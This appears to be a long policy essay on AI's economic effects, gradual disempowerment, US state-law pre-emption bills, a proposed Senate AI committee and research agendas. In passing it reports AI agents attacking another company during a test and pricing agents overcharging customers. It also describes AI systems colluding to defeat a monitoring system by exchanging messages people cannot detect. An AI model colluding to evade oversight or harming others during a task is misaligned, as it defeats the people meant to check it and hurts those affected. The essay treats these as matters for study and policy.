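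The argument about safety is separate, because criminals can use AI to attack a company without any company having to reorganise first. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the economic half of the thesis that AI is normal but thought the risks could justify extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, replied that restrictions on releasing models would gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are never far behind the best. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Examples include paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and schools defend their networks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures are not specific to AI, because they would help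 with attacks of any origin.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues than against people who expect a sudden takeover, because gradual disempowerment assumes gradual change. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a technology can arrive gradually without being continuous with earlier ones. Electricity took decades to spread, but it never made decisions for the managers who installed it. Slow adoption does give people time to notice the problem and respond.

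### What the evidence of 2026 can settle

The two views differ on whether some essential work will always need people, whether people can control processes in which AI does most of the tasks, and whether institutions will respond in time.

Kapoor and Narayanan report, drawing on Thompson's essay, that American growth has been average, unemployment has been below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. The payroll data discussed earlier show a decline mainly in the hiring of young people. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts this pattern, but so does that of Kulveit and colleagues, who include a simplified model in which wages rise before they collapse, as in the invented economy earlier. A healthy job market today is therefore not evidence for one view over the other. A long fall in the labour share while output grew quickly would be more informative.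 Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of output separately from that of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

AI research is the best place to look for evidence on control, because automation has gone furthest there. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress was twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without that help.

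Narayanan has commented on a chart in which Anthropic tracks how much of its work AI does. The highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. At many software companies, AI already writes nearly all the code, but the companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. The evidence so far supports him, in that people still direct the process.

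It is harder to say whether they control it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise them closely. An engineer who approves a thousand changes a day is still part of the process but may understand little of it, and employment figures would not show how much the engineer understands. The experiments with teams of agents also suggest that faults can be missed between tasks, which is where Narayanan expects people to be most useful. Better measures of control would be how often people reject or correct what AI produces and whether they catch the errors that matter.

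Institutions have a mixed record. California's DMV took Waymo's cars off the freeways in November, which shows that a state agency can still restrain part of one of the world's largest companies. But RealPage sued to overturn New York's law on rent-setting software. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. They blame accumulated procedure and the many points at which someone can block a policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions a source of stability that also needs serious reform. On this point, they differ from Kulveit's group mostly in how hopeful they are.

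Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could prove them wrong. In the 2025 guide, they expected bottlenecks outside the technology to limit its effects, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. This exception had become more prominent by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such break with the past, though he did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work at once. Commenting on Anthropic's chart, he suggested that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

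Such a rule would leave most of the other danger in place. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a closed loop in any laboratory, because ordinary firms and ministries could replace people one task at a time with AI systems that people designed.

### Aligning the economy as well as the software

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame the economy's goals more than its declining need for people. They argue that if an economy pursues endless growth at the expense of human wellbeing and the environment, AI developed within it will probably do the same. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher output.

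Their main proposal is to replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards without pushing any one goal to an extreme. As a guide, they suggest the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least people need and its outer ring the most the planet can bear. A satisficing policy aims for the space between the rings, whereas a policy of maximising output has no upper limit.

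O'Neill and colleagues are persuasive about incentives. The pricing agents overcharged customers because their firms wanted profit, and companies racing one another may neglect safety for the same reason. But O'Neill and colleagues go too far when they say that building advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would train the AI to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models on narrower goals, such as correct answers or satisfied users, and few of these resemble national output. A cooperative with no interest in profit could also make the mistake that led the boat-racing program to circle for points. Changing the economy would therefore help mostly with social alignment.

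Most of the remedies do not depend on AI. O'Neill and colleagues list the eight policies that appear most often in the literature on degrowth, the branch of post-growth thinking that is most critical of technology. None mentions AI. They include a universal basic income, shorter working hours, a job guarantee, limits on income, caps on resource use and not-for-profit cooperatives. A cap on energy use, for example, works the same way whatever drives demand. If AI halved the energy needed for each product but output tripled, total energy use would rise by 50 per cent. The cap would prevent that rise without anyone having to work out how much of it AI caused.

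A few of the proposals concern AI itself. Governments could set "compute budgets" that limit how much computing AI companies use, or put AI development under an international body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Developers could train systems to satisfice, which means accepting a good enough result instead of seeking the best one, and build specialised tools instead of agents that act on their own. Specialised tools would also slow gradual disempowerment, because people would keep making the decisions. But firms that found agents cheaper would have a strong reason to evade a rule requiring specialised tools.

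AI can also strengthen the case for an older policy without changing its design. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, on estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. On estimates from 2023, that relationship weakened or reversed. If AI threatens work that people value, a basic income would replace their pay but not what they liked about the job. O'Neill and colleagues therefore favour a job guarantee that pays people for useful work markets undervalue, such as environmental restoration and mental health support.

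A job guarantee would give people pay and purpose, but less leverage than an ordinary job. If the state could manage without their work, a strike would put little pressure on it. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that very advanced AI could help a society allocate goods by need instead of price, with citizens choosing between options that AI systems had prepared. Kulveit and colleagues would see a danger in this, because a government that distributed everything would have great power over its citizens, few of whom could check the options put before them.

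Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more firms and countries gain by avoiding it. In the longer term, they would like AI "delegates" that could represent people's interests at the speed of an automated economy. AI researchers would have to build these delegates and make them trustworthy.

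If the power to refuse orders matters most in armies and police forces, a legislature could start by requiring that people hold certain posts there. It could write that rule without knowing anything about neural networks. However, a country that kept human soldiers while its rivals automated might be weaker in a war, so governments would probably have to agree on the rule.

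## Whether AI needs laws and committees of its own

A law could reserve certain army posts for people without mentioning AI. Many legislators want laws that do mention it, and the arguments about those laws resemble a dispute American lawyers had over the internet in the 1990s.

### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference at the University of Chicago that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a "law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. They apply general rules to these cases, such as sales law for a sale and negligence law for a kick. He argued that a course collecting all the horse cases would therefore be shallow and miss the principles that unify them. A student who learned the general rules could apply them to horses or to computers.

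Easterbrook's second argument was that legislators often make mistakes out of ignorance, and make more of them when technology is changing quickly. He advised them to make rules clear, create property rights where none existed, make it easy for people to bargain, and otherwise let cyberspace develop.

Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He agreed that a law course should teach something about law in general, but he thought a course on internet law did so. Legal threats constrain behaviour, but so do social norms, prices and what Lessig called architecture, the way people have built a place or a program.

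One of Lessig's examples was the sale of pornography to children. In a shop, a boy has trouble hiding his age. Website operators in the 1990s could not see their visitors, so the same prohibition achieved much less online. Legislators could require every site to check that its visitors were adults, or they could require browser makers to add a setting that signalled to sites when a child was using the computer, which would spare adults from proving their age. Both laws would work by changing the software. Governments can use physical design in the same way, but walls and roads are harder to alter than code, so lawyers had paid less attention to it. Lessig also worried that people might not recognise a government policy once it was built into a program.

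Easterbrook was mainly discussing which rules judges should apply, and Lessig was mainly discussing which tools legislators can use. Both could therefore be right, and experience over the past thirty years suggests that they largely were.

General law coped well with buying and selling. Easterbrook wrote the 1996 opinion in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that enforced a licence packed inside a box of software. He relied on ordinary sales law and compared the licence to the terms printed on a ticket. Courts later treated terms that customers click to accept in much the same way. In 2018 the Supreme Court let states collect sales tax from online sellers with no premises in the state, which removed an advantage those sellers had over local shops. Shops, banks and employers now do much of their business online, so a course on everything that happens there would have to cover nearly all of law.

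But some internet-specific statutes have lasted. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users write. A New York court had earlier held that a service that moderated its users' posts could be liable for them, which gave services a reason not to moderate. A 1998 act made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Both statutes deal with how companies design their systems, which is where Lessig expected the internet to differ.

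Several of the automation cases also fit his argument, such as the ordering software that stopped agents from paying before they had read their messages.

### The argument for relying on old law

Dickinson makes the case for general law in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later tried to control it. Novels, comic books, radio and video games also caused alarm.

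Dickinson gives several reasons to expect laws written during such alarms to be bad. Legislators cannot learn enough about a technology that is still changing. Large companies have more to gain from shaping the rules than any single voter, so the rules tend to favour them. Once an agency has adopted a rule, the procedure for changing it can be so slow that the rule outlives the technology. He concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and that judges should make most of the changes case by case.

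His history leaves out cars, aircraft and medicines, which also acquired laws of their own. Hardly anyone would abolish pilots' licences on the grounds that earlier forms of transport didn't need them. A list of technologies that people feared too much cannot show how often such fears are mistaken.

He has better evidence about company size. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Another, Mastodon, said it did not have the means to comply. A compliance system that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as recent AI bills do.

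_What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives some of the same advice but bases it on a very different critique. It argues that the term "AI" covers computational methods, products, infrastructure and imagined future systems that have little in common. When people talk about these as one powerful agent, they blame AI itself and overlook the companies and officials who decided to build or use it. Protesters who warn that AI might end civilisation can also help the companies they oppose, because the warning makes the product seem impressive. Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to hold companies accountable and to apply existing regulation in new ways.

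Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay under the long-established doctrine of negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

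Luccioni and LaCroix go too far in claiming that AI policy must fail if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies. Foods share no common essence either, and food safety laws work reasonably well because legislators define "food" for the purpose at hand. A bad definition can ruin a law, which is a reason to examine each definition and to prefer narrow ones.

### Where general law runs out

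Some general laws contain words that assume a human being. Dickinson writes that "Fraud is still fraud", but fraud usually requires somebody who knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If a sales program invents a claim that nobody at the company knew about, the customer may have to rely on another doctrine, as Air Canada's customer did. Antitrust law requires an "agreement", and California's vehicle code required a "driver" before police could write a ticket. Judges can interpret some of these words broadly, but legislators may have to replace others.

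General law also tends to act after somebody has been hurt, and for very large harms the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year.

The company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so it expects to lose only

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

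A company that could not pay for all the harm an accident would cause may refuse to spend $50 million a year on a precaution that removes the risk, even if the precaution would save the public 20 times its cost. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. It is a good reason for safety rules that apply before an accident, but it applies equally to chemical plants. A legislature could address it with a general law requiring anyone who runs such a risk to carry insurance or submit to inspection. The legislature would need technical knowledge of AI mainly to work out which AI companies run the risk.

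### What is different about general-purpose AI

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case for treating some AI differently. It separates programs built for one task, such as scoring loan applications, from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For a decade, regulators developed tools for task-specific programs, including audits and impact assessments. Four differences between the two kinds of AI make those tools work less well on general-purpose models.

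The first is that a general-purpose model has too many uses to be a good target for regulation. Tools that score job applicants, borrowers or tenants raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A model that also writes children's stories, drafts contracts and checks code raises different worries in each use. A rule aimed at the model has to ignore those differences and rely on features that all the uses share, such as the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it.

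General-purpose models are also harder to test. To test a program that predicts which borrowers will repay, an evaluator can hold back some past borrowers' records from training, have the program predict whether those borrowers repaid, and count the errors. Another evaluator with the same records would get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single correct output to check against, so evaluators give it sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Those questions often differ greatly from what customers later ask the model to do.

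The third difference is that general-purpose models raise legal questions that hardly came up before, and regulators need different experts to answer them. For example, a model that generates stories raises questions about creative rights, which a specialist in lending discrimination is not trained to answer.

Finally, responsibility is spread along a chain of companies. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the finished product. The company that adapts the model may not know how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what that company will use it for. If a lender uses the product and it discriminates against borrowers, the lender is answerable under existing law but may have no way of finding the cause.

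Some legislators have confused predictive AI with generative AI. A New York bill defined AI broadly enough to include programs that make predictions, although its provisions against the theft of model weights were clearly meant for generative models. A New Mexico bill made the opposite mistake. It covered systems that generate content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output, a requirement that suits predictive systems such as credit scoring but makes little sense for a generated poem.

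Wang and colleagues recommend regulating how general-purpose models are used and the effects, rather than writing a law for the models themselves. They also recommend looking at everything that contributes to a harm, including the parts that involve no AI, and using technical thresholds sparingly. The models' distinctive features therefore give lawmakers more reason to strengthen lending, employment and medical law than to write one law about AI.

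Their recommendation works less well for harms that happen before anyone has a use for the model. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July did so during a test. They had no customer, and no law on lending or medicine would have applied to them. Nor would such laws apply to a thief who copies a model from the developer's computers. To cover these cases, a legislature has to regulate how companies develop and test their models, and it needs a way to specify which models the rules cover.

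California's law on the most advanced models, known as SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. If developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing, a model that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations this year would need only 0.5 × 10^26 next year, and the law would no longer cover it. The threshold is still useful for a while because officials can check it before anybody knows what the model can do, but somebody has to keep revising it.

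### Congress and the moratorium of 2025

Several American lawmakers want to stop states from passing AI laws, so they have had to define how AI law differs from other law. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A bill that displaced every state law affecting AI in any way would also displace the laws against fraud and negligence, so pre-emption proposals usually spare "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI.

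In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill defined automated decision systems to include scores derived from statistical modelling. A state law on the risk scores that courts use could therefore have become unenforceable, even though most of those scores involve no machine learning.

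*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recounts that during Senate negotiations, supporters shortened the moratorium to five years, tied it to federal broadband funding and added an exception for generally applicable laws. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to take the moratorium out of the bill.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, objects less to pre-emption itself than to its timing and breadth. When Americans began lighting their homes with electricity in the 1880s, cities regulated it. States took over from 1907. Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, and it left retail sales to the states. If Congress had banned state regulation in the 1880s, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians. A 1978 act stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but it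 did not affect state laws on damaged luggage or zoning around airports.

Easterbrook's warning about ignorance also applies to a moratorium on state laws, even though some of the moratorium's supporters might be expected to welcome the warning. Legislators who know too little about a technology to regulate it also know too little to decide which state laws will be unnecessary for the next ten years. A moratorium is easier to repeal than a whole system of regulation, but while it lasts, states cannot try out rules that Congress might later want to copy.

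The main argument against state AI laws is that a company may have to comply with fifty different ones. Bullock accepts that this could become a problem and that early rules can be hard to undo, but in late 2025 he found that the state laws in force placed no significant burden on developers.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws, except those on child safety or states' own use of AI. He left the definition of an AI law to the officials drawing up the list and to Congress.

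### What "generally applicable" might mean

It can be hard to tell whether a particular law falls under the exception for generally applicable laws. SB 53 clearly does not, because it explicitly places duties on AI developers, while an ordinary fraud statute clearly does. Bullock (2025) explains in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that experts disagree about many of the cases in between, and that existing court decisions give little guidance.

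One of his examples is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians from unauthorised copies of their voices. It covers copies made with any technology, so it would apply to a skilled sound engineer who used no AI. But legislators plainly passed it because AI had made such copies cheap and convincing. The act also makes people liable for distributing an "algorithm, software, tool" or other technology whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Few products other than AI would fit that description today.

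A court could look at the act's wording and would probably find most of it generally applicable. It could look at the legislators' purpose and conclude that it is not. Or it could ask whom the law burdens, a test that could also cover laws nobody wrote with AI in mind. For example, a hypothetical state law might require a named employee to spend ten minutes reviewing every refused loan. A small bank whose staff already read each application would have little extra work. An online lender whose software refuses 10,000 applications a day would need about 1,667 hours of review daily, or some 208 full-time employees. The law's wording is neutral and its purpose might be too, but the burden falls almost entirely on the lender that automated.

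Each reading has a drawback. If the test is a law's wording, a state can save any law by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "any technological means", and pre-emption achieves little beyond changing how states draft laws. If the test is the law's purpose, judges have to work out why a hundred or more legislators voted as they did. If the test is the burden the law imposes, companies can escape a general law by automating, because any rule requiring human attention costs a company more as it hands more work to software. That would fully justify Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint about exceptional treatment.

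Tennessee's interests mattered in the Senate as well. Marsha Blackburn, one of its senators, negotiated with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter there, over a version that would have spared laws protecting people's voices and likenesses, as long as they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She withdrew her support within days and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. The condition would have let a company challenge even these laws in court by arguing that they burdened AI too heavily.

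### Development, deployment and catastrophe

The next serious attempt instead separated developing AI from using it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* gives the wording as "targeting the development of AI models". States could still have regulated how people use AI, and the draft again exempted generally applicable laws.

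Unlike the moratorium, the draft put federal rules in place of the state laws it removed. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Only the largest developers would also have had to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

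The line between developing a model and using it matches some of the differences that Wang and colleagues describe, but state laws often cover both. In an example from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a state rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive under the draft, but a rule that could be met only by retraining the chatbot might not, even if both aimed to protect children. By the remedy test, the retraining rule deals with an AI problem and the other hardly does, so the draft would have left states free to act mainly where the remedy did not involve the model.

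The draft's section on jobs had another problem of definition. It would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor", and to estimate what share of the job losses AI had caused. Employers know more about why they cut jobs than an economist with payroll data does, but they have an incentive to exaggerate AI's role if they want to impress investors, or to play it down if they fear bad publicity.

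Critics focused on pre-emption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would make federal standards the most that states could require rather than the least. The consumer group Public Knowledge objected that states would lose even mild rules on transparency.

The sponsors then rewrote the clause, and in July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill pre-empts state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and states keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Public Knowledge now supports the bill. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in *Trahan, Obernolte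 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, also from Trahan's office, that the bill also ties coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development. A spending test is harder to get around than a computing threshold, because a more efficient training method does not by itself reduce the research budget.

In about a year, then, the test for displacing a state law went from whether it regulates AI, to whether it regulates the making of AI, to whether it deals with a certain kind of harm. The difference for actual laws is large. No court has ruled on any of the three, so the entries below are only the likely outcomes:

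| State law | 2025 moratorium, with its exception | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety law for advanced models (SB 53) | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced where it covers the same risks |
| California's rule that developers summarise their training data | Displaced | Displaced | Probably kept |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unclear | Probably kept | Kept |
| New York's ban on rent-setting software | Probably displaced | Kept | Kept |
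| An ordinary fraud statute | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The last version is the easiest to apply, because a judge can compare a state law with the list of federal duties without deciding what AI is or why a legislature was worried about it. It also follows Bullock's advice that pre-emption should be no wider than the federal policy that comes with it. Some cases would still be hard, such as a state privacy law that made developers guard their models against theft, which would both protect personal data and reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

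### A Senate committee for AI

The same question came up in November 2026 about how the Senate is organised. After their gains in the midterm elections, Democrats began debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. He asked that the next leader have a plan for regulating AI from the first day and consider a select committee on AI with the power and resources to keep up with the technology (Sen. John Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

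Hickenlooper would ask a lot of such a committee. His letter moves from young people who cannot find a first job to families' energy bills, farmers' water, extreme inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism. He also wants independent testing of models, and would consider banning recursive self-improvement. Existing committees already handle nearly all of these subjects:

| Problem in the letter | Senate committee that already covers it | Would the remedy change AI systems? |
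|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Mostly not |
| Higher electricity bills | Energy and Natural Resources | No |
| Water used by data centres | Environment and Public Works; Agriculture | No |
| Extreme inequality | Finance, which writes tax law | No |
| Too little competition | Judiciary | Mostly not |
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Homeland Security; Armed Services; Intelligence | Partly |
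| Testing of models and limits on self-improvement | Commerce, Science and Transportation | Yes |

Easterbrook could have used the first five rows as examples. A data centre raises electricity bills the same way an aluminium smelter does, by using a great deal of power and requiring new lines. Hickenlooper also wants data centres to pay for their own grid upgrades (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). An energy committee could require that of every large new customer without having to know what the computers were doing.

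A select committee makes more sense as a way of sharing knowledge. The tax and labour committees both need to know which tasks AI will take over, and the energy and defence committees both need to know how fast developers will build new computing centres. At present each committee has to find out for itself, and the companies can give each a slightly different account. One group of senators with expert staff could question the companies once and share what it learned with the other committees.

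Much depends on whether the committee could also send bills to the full Senate. Hickenlooper writes that it would "complement" the others, which leaves this open. Congress has tried both arrangements. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee of the two chambers had almost complete control over legislation on atomic energy. Its members became experts, but they also became promoters of the industry, and Congress eventually divided their work among other committees. The House committee on global warming, created in 2007, could hold hearings but not write legislation, and a new majority abolished it in 2011.

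Gioino reports that Hickenlooper would regulate the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, so the atomic committee is an especially relevant warning. Dickinson's argument about large companies also applies to AI companies. If AI had its own committee, a company that now has to persuade senators on half a dozen committees could concentrate on that one, whose members would gain importance as the industry grew. On the other hand, a bill that covers jobs, electricity and model testing may now have to pass through several committees, any of which can delay it.

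A temporary committee with a narrow subject would avoid some of these problems. In 1998 the Senate set up a special committee on the year 2000 problem, the danger that computers storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. The fault could have affected banks, hospitals and power stations, and other committees were already responsible for each of those. But the cause everywhere was the same software fault, so one committee could follow the repairs across the economy. It closed in 2000, when the work was done. Testing advanced models and limiting self-improvement would suit such a committee fairly well, although nobody can say when that work would be finished.

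If the Senate mainly lacks expertise, it could get it without a new committee. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote technical reports for any committee that needed them. A similar office could explain AI to the tax and energy committees without anyone having to decide which bills were AI bills. It would do less to reduce the delay Hickenlooper complains about, because an advisory office cannot bring a bill to a vote.

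## How research agendas divide the work

Researchers writing an agenda, a list of open questions they want other people to work on, face a choice similar to the Senate's about which questions to include and which experts to address. Unemployment is a good problem for comparing agendas because Shah and Kovarik agreed that it was not a job for AI researchers, but at least one well-funded list treats it as something AI researchers must get right.

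### Where four agendas put unemployment

Economists give unemployment the most space. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution, safety risks and the transition to a new economy. It covers only "transformative" AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a definition under which such AI would make total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average.

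Unemployment comes up under three of the nine challenges. Under income distribution, economists would study whether AI displaces most workers or raises demand for some of them. Under transition dynamics, they would ask how societies can prepare for sudden mass unemployment, and under well-being, what people would do without jobs. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), an earlier draft, points out that retirees often become happier, while people who lose their jobs against their will become less happy. It asks whether policy could give displaced workers some of what makes retirement pleasant.

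The draft also treats part of AI safety as work for economists. A company that rushes out a new model gets much of the benefit while everyone shares the risk, and economists have long studied such externalities. They could design incentives for safer development, or work out when faster growth would be worth some risk of human extinction. In 2026 the agenda appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, where people who build AI systems may read it.

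Technical safety researchers draw a much narrower boundary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of more than 100 people from companies, universities and governments. It covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, none of which is unemployment. The closest area, AI agents in the economy, covers making agents reliable, protecting them from hidden instructions and tracing what they do.

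*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also excluded policy research. The 2026 edition keeps that exclusion but gives "societal resilience" its own part, because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. That part includes designing reputation and contract systems for AI agents, and designing institutions that could prevent gradual disempowerment. Many economists and lawyers would call this policy research, so the boundary has moved further than the scope statement suggests.

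Google DeepMind's agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), states more explicitly what it omits. Its lead author is Rohin Shah, who had wanted economists and political theorists to take on many of Kovarik's questions. The agenda describes technical work as only part of what is needed, and governance as at least as important. It sets aside "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, because they need "bespoke approaches". Mass unemployment would probably count as a structural risk.

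Kovarik and Dennis, the other two participants in the 2020 exchange, helped write *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an agenda on groups of AI agents. It lists three ways such groups can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. It includes only risks that are new, much harder or different in kind when several agents interact. Unemployment is not among the three failures or the seven risk factors behind them.

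The agenda treats collusion more broadly than a competition economist would. Besides price setting, it covers cases where developers use one AI system to check another. The check fails if the two systems cooperate, for example by exchanging messages that people cannot detect. An economist who studied only markets would have no reason to look for this kind of cooperation.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest and oldest of the lists. It reviews research up to January 2023 on ten problems that a funding programme called AI2050 had chosen, ranging from making AI more capable to managing the "philosophical disruptions" it causes. Economic disruption is the fifth, and the review describes it, like the other nine, as a problem that AI researchers must get right.

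| Agenda | Mainly for | Where unemployment appears | Mostly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics of transformative AI | Economists | Under income distribution, well-being and transition | How to train safe systems |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Technical safety researchers | In none of the seven policy areas | Policy research and narrow systems |
| Multi-agent risks | AI researchers, with help from other fields | In none of the failures or risk factors | Risks from single systems |
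| Ten hard problems | AI researchers | As a problem of its own | Very little |

Robodebt would not fit well into any of the four. Its software was not transformative or general-purpose, and it did not consist of interacting agents. It also did not learn, so a list of hard problems in AI would probably not include it.

### Dividing by topic, skill or stage

The two narrower agendas divide the work by topic, so readers can quickly tell whether a question is in scope and reviewers can compare proposals on the same subject.

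However, dividing work by topic can leave gaps around problems that need several kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues report that the science on AI-generated images of child abuse is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Researchers had also predicted some of the past year's other AI incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were too weak. An agenda that excludes policy research can describe such obstacles but can't include research on how to remove them.

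Dividing by skill starts from the methods a question needs. Economists already know how to analyse externalities, for example, so they can study a race between AI companies without learning to train a neural network. But a field's name is only a rough guide to its members' skills. Ruan stresses that the economics of AI is not a single literature. An expert on wages may know little about market design, and experts on either may know little about catastrophic risk.

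People also tend to treat a question as belonging to their own field, and AI researchers can then spend years rediscovering known results. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose five people compare answers A, B and C. Three of them rank A above B and B above C, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last. If the developer scores each answer by the number of comparisons it wins, the results are:

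- A: 3 wins against B + 3 against C = 6
- B: 2 wins against A + 5 against C = 7
- C: 2 wins against A + 0 against B = 2

The model learns that B is best, although three of the five people prefer A. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranked first, A would have beaten B by three to two.

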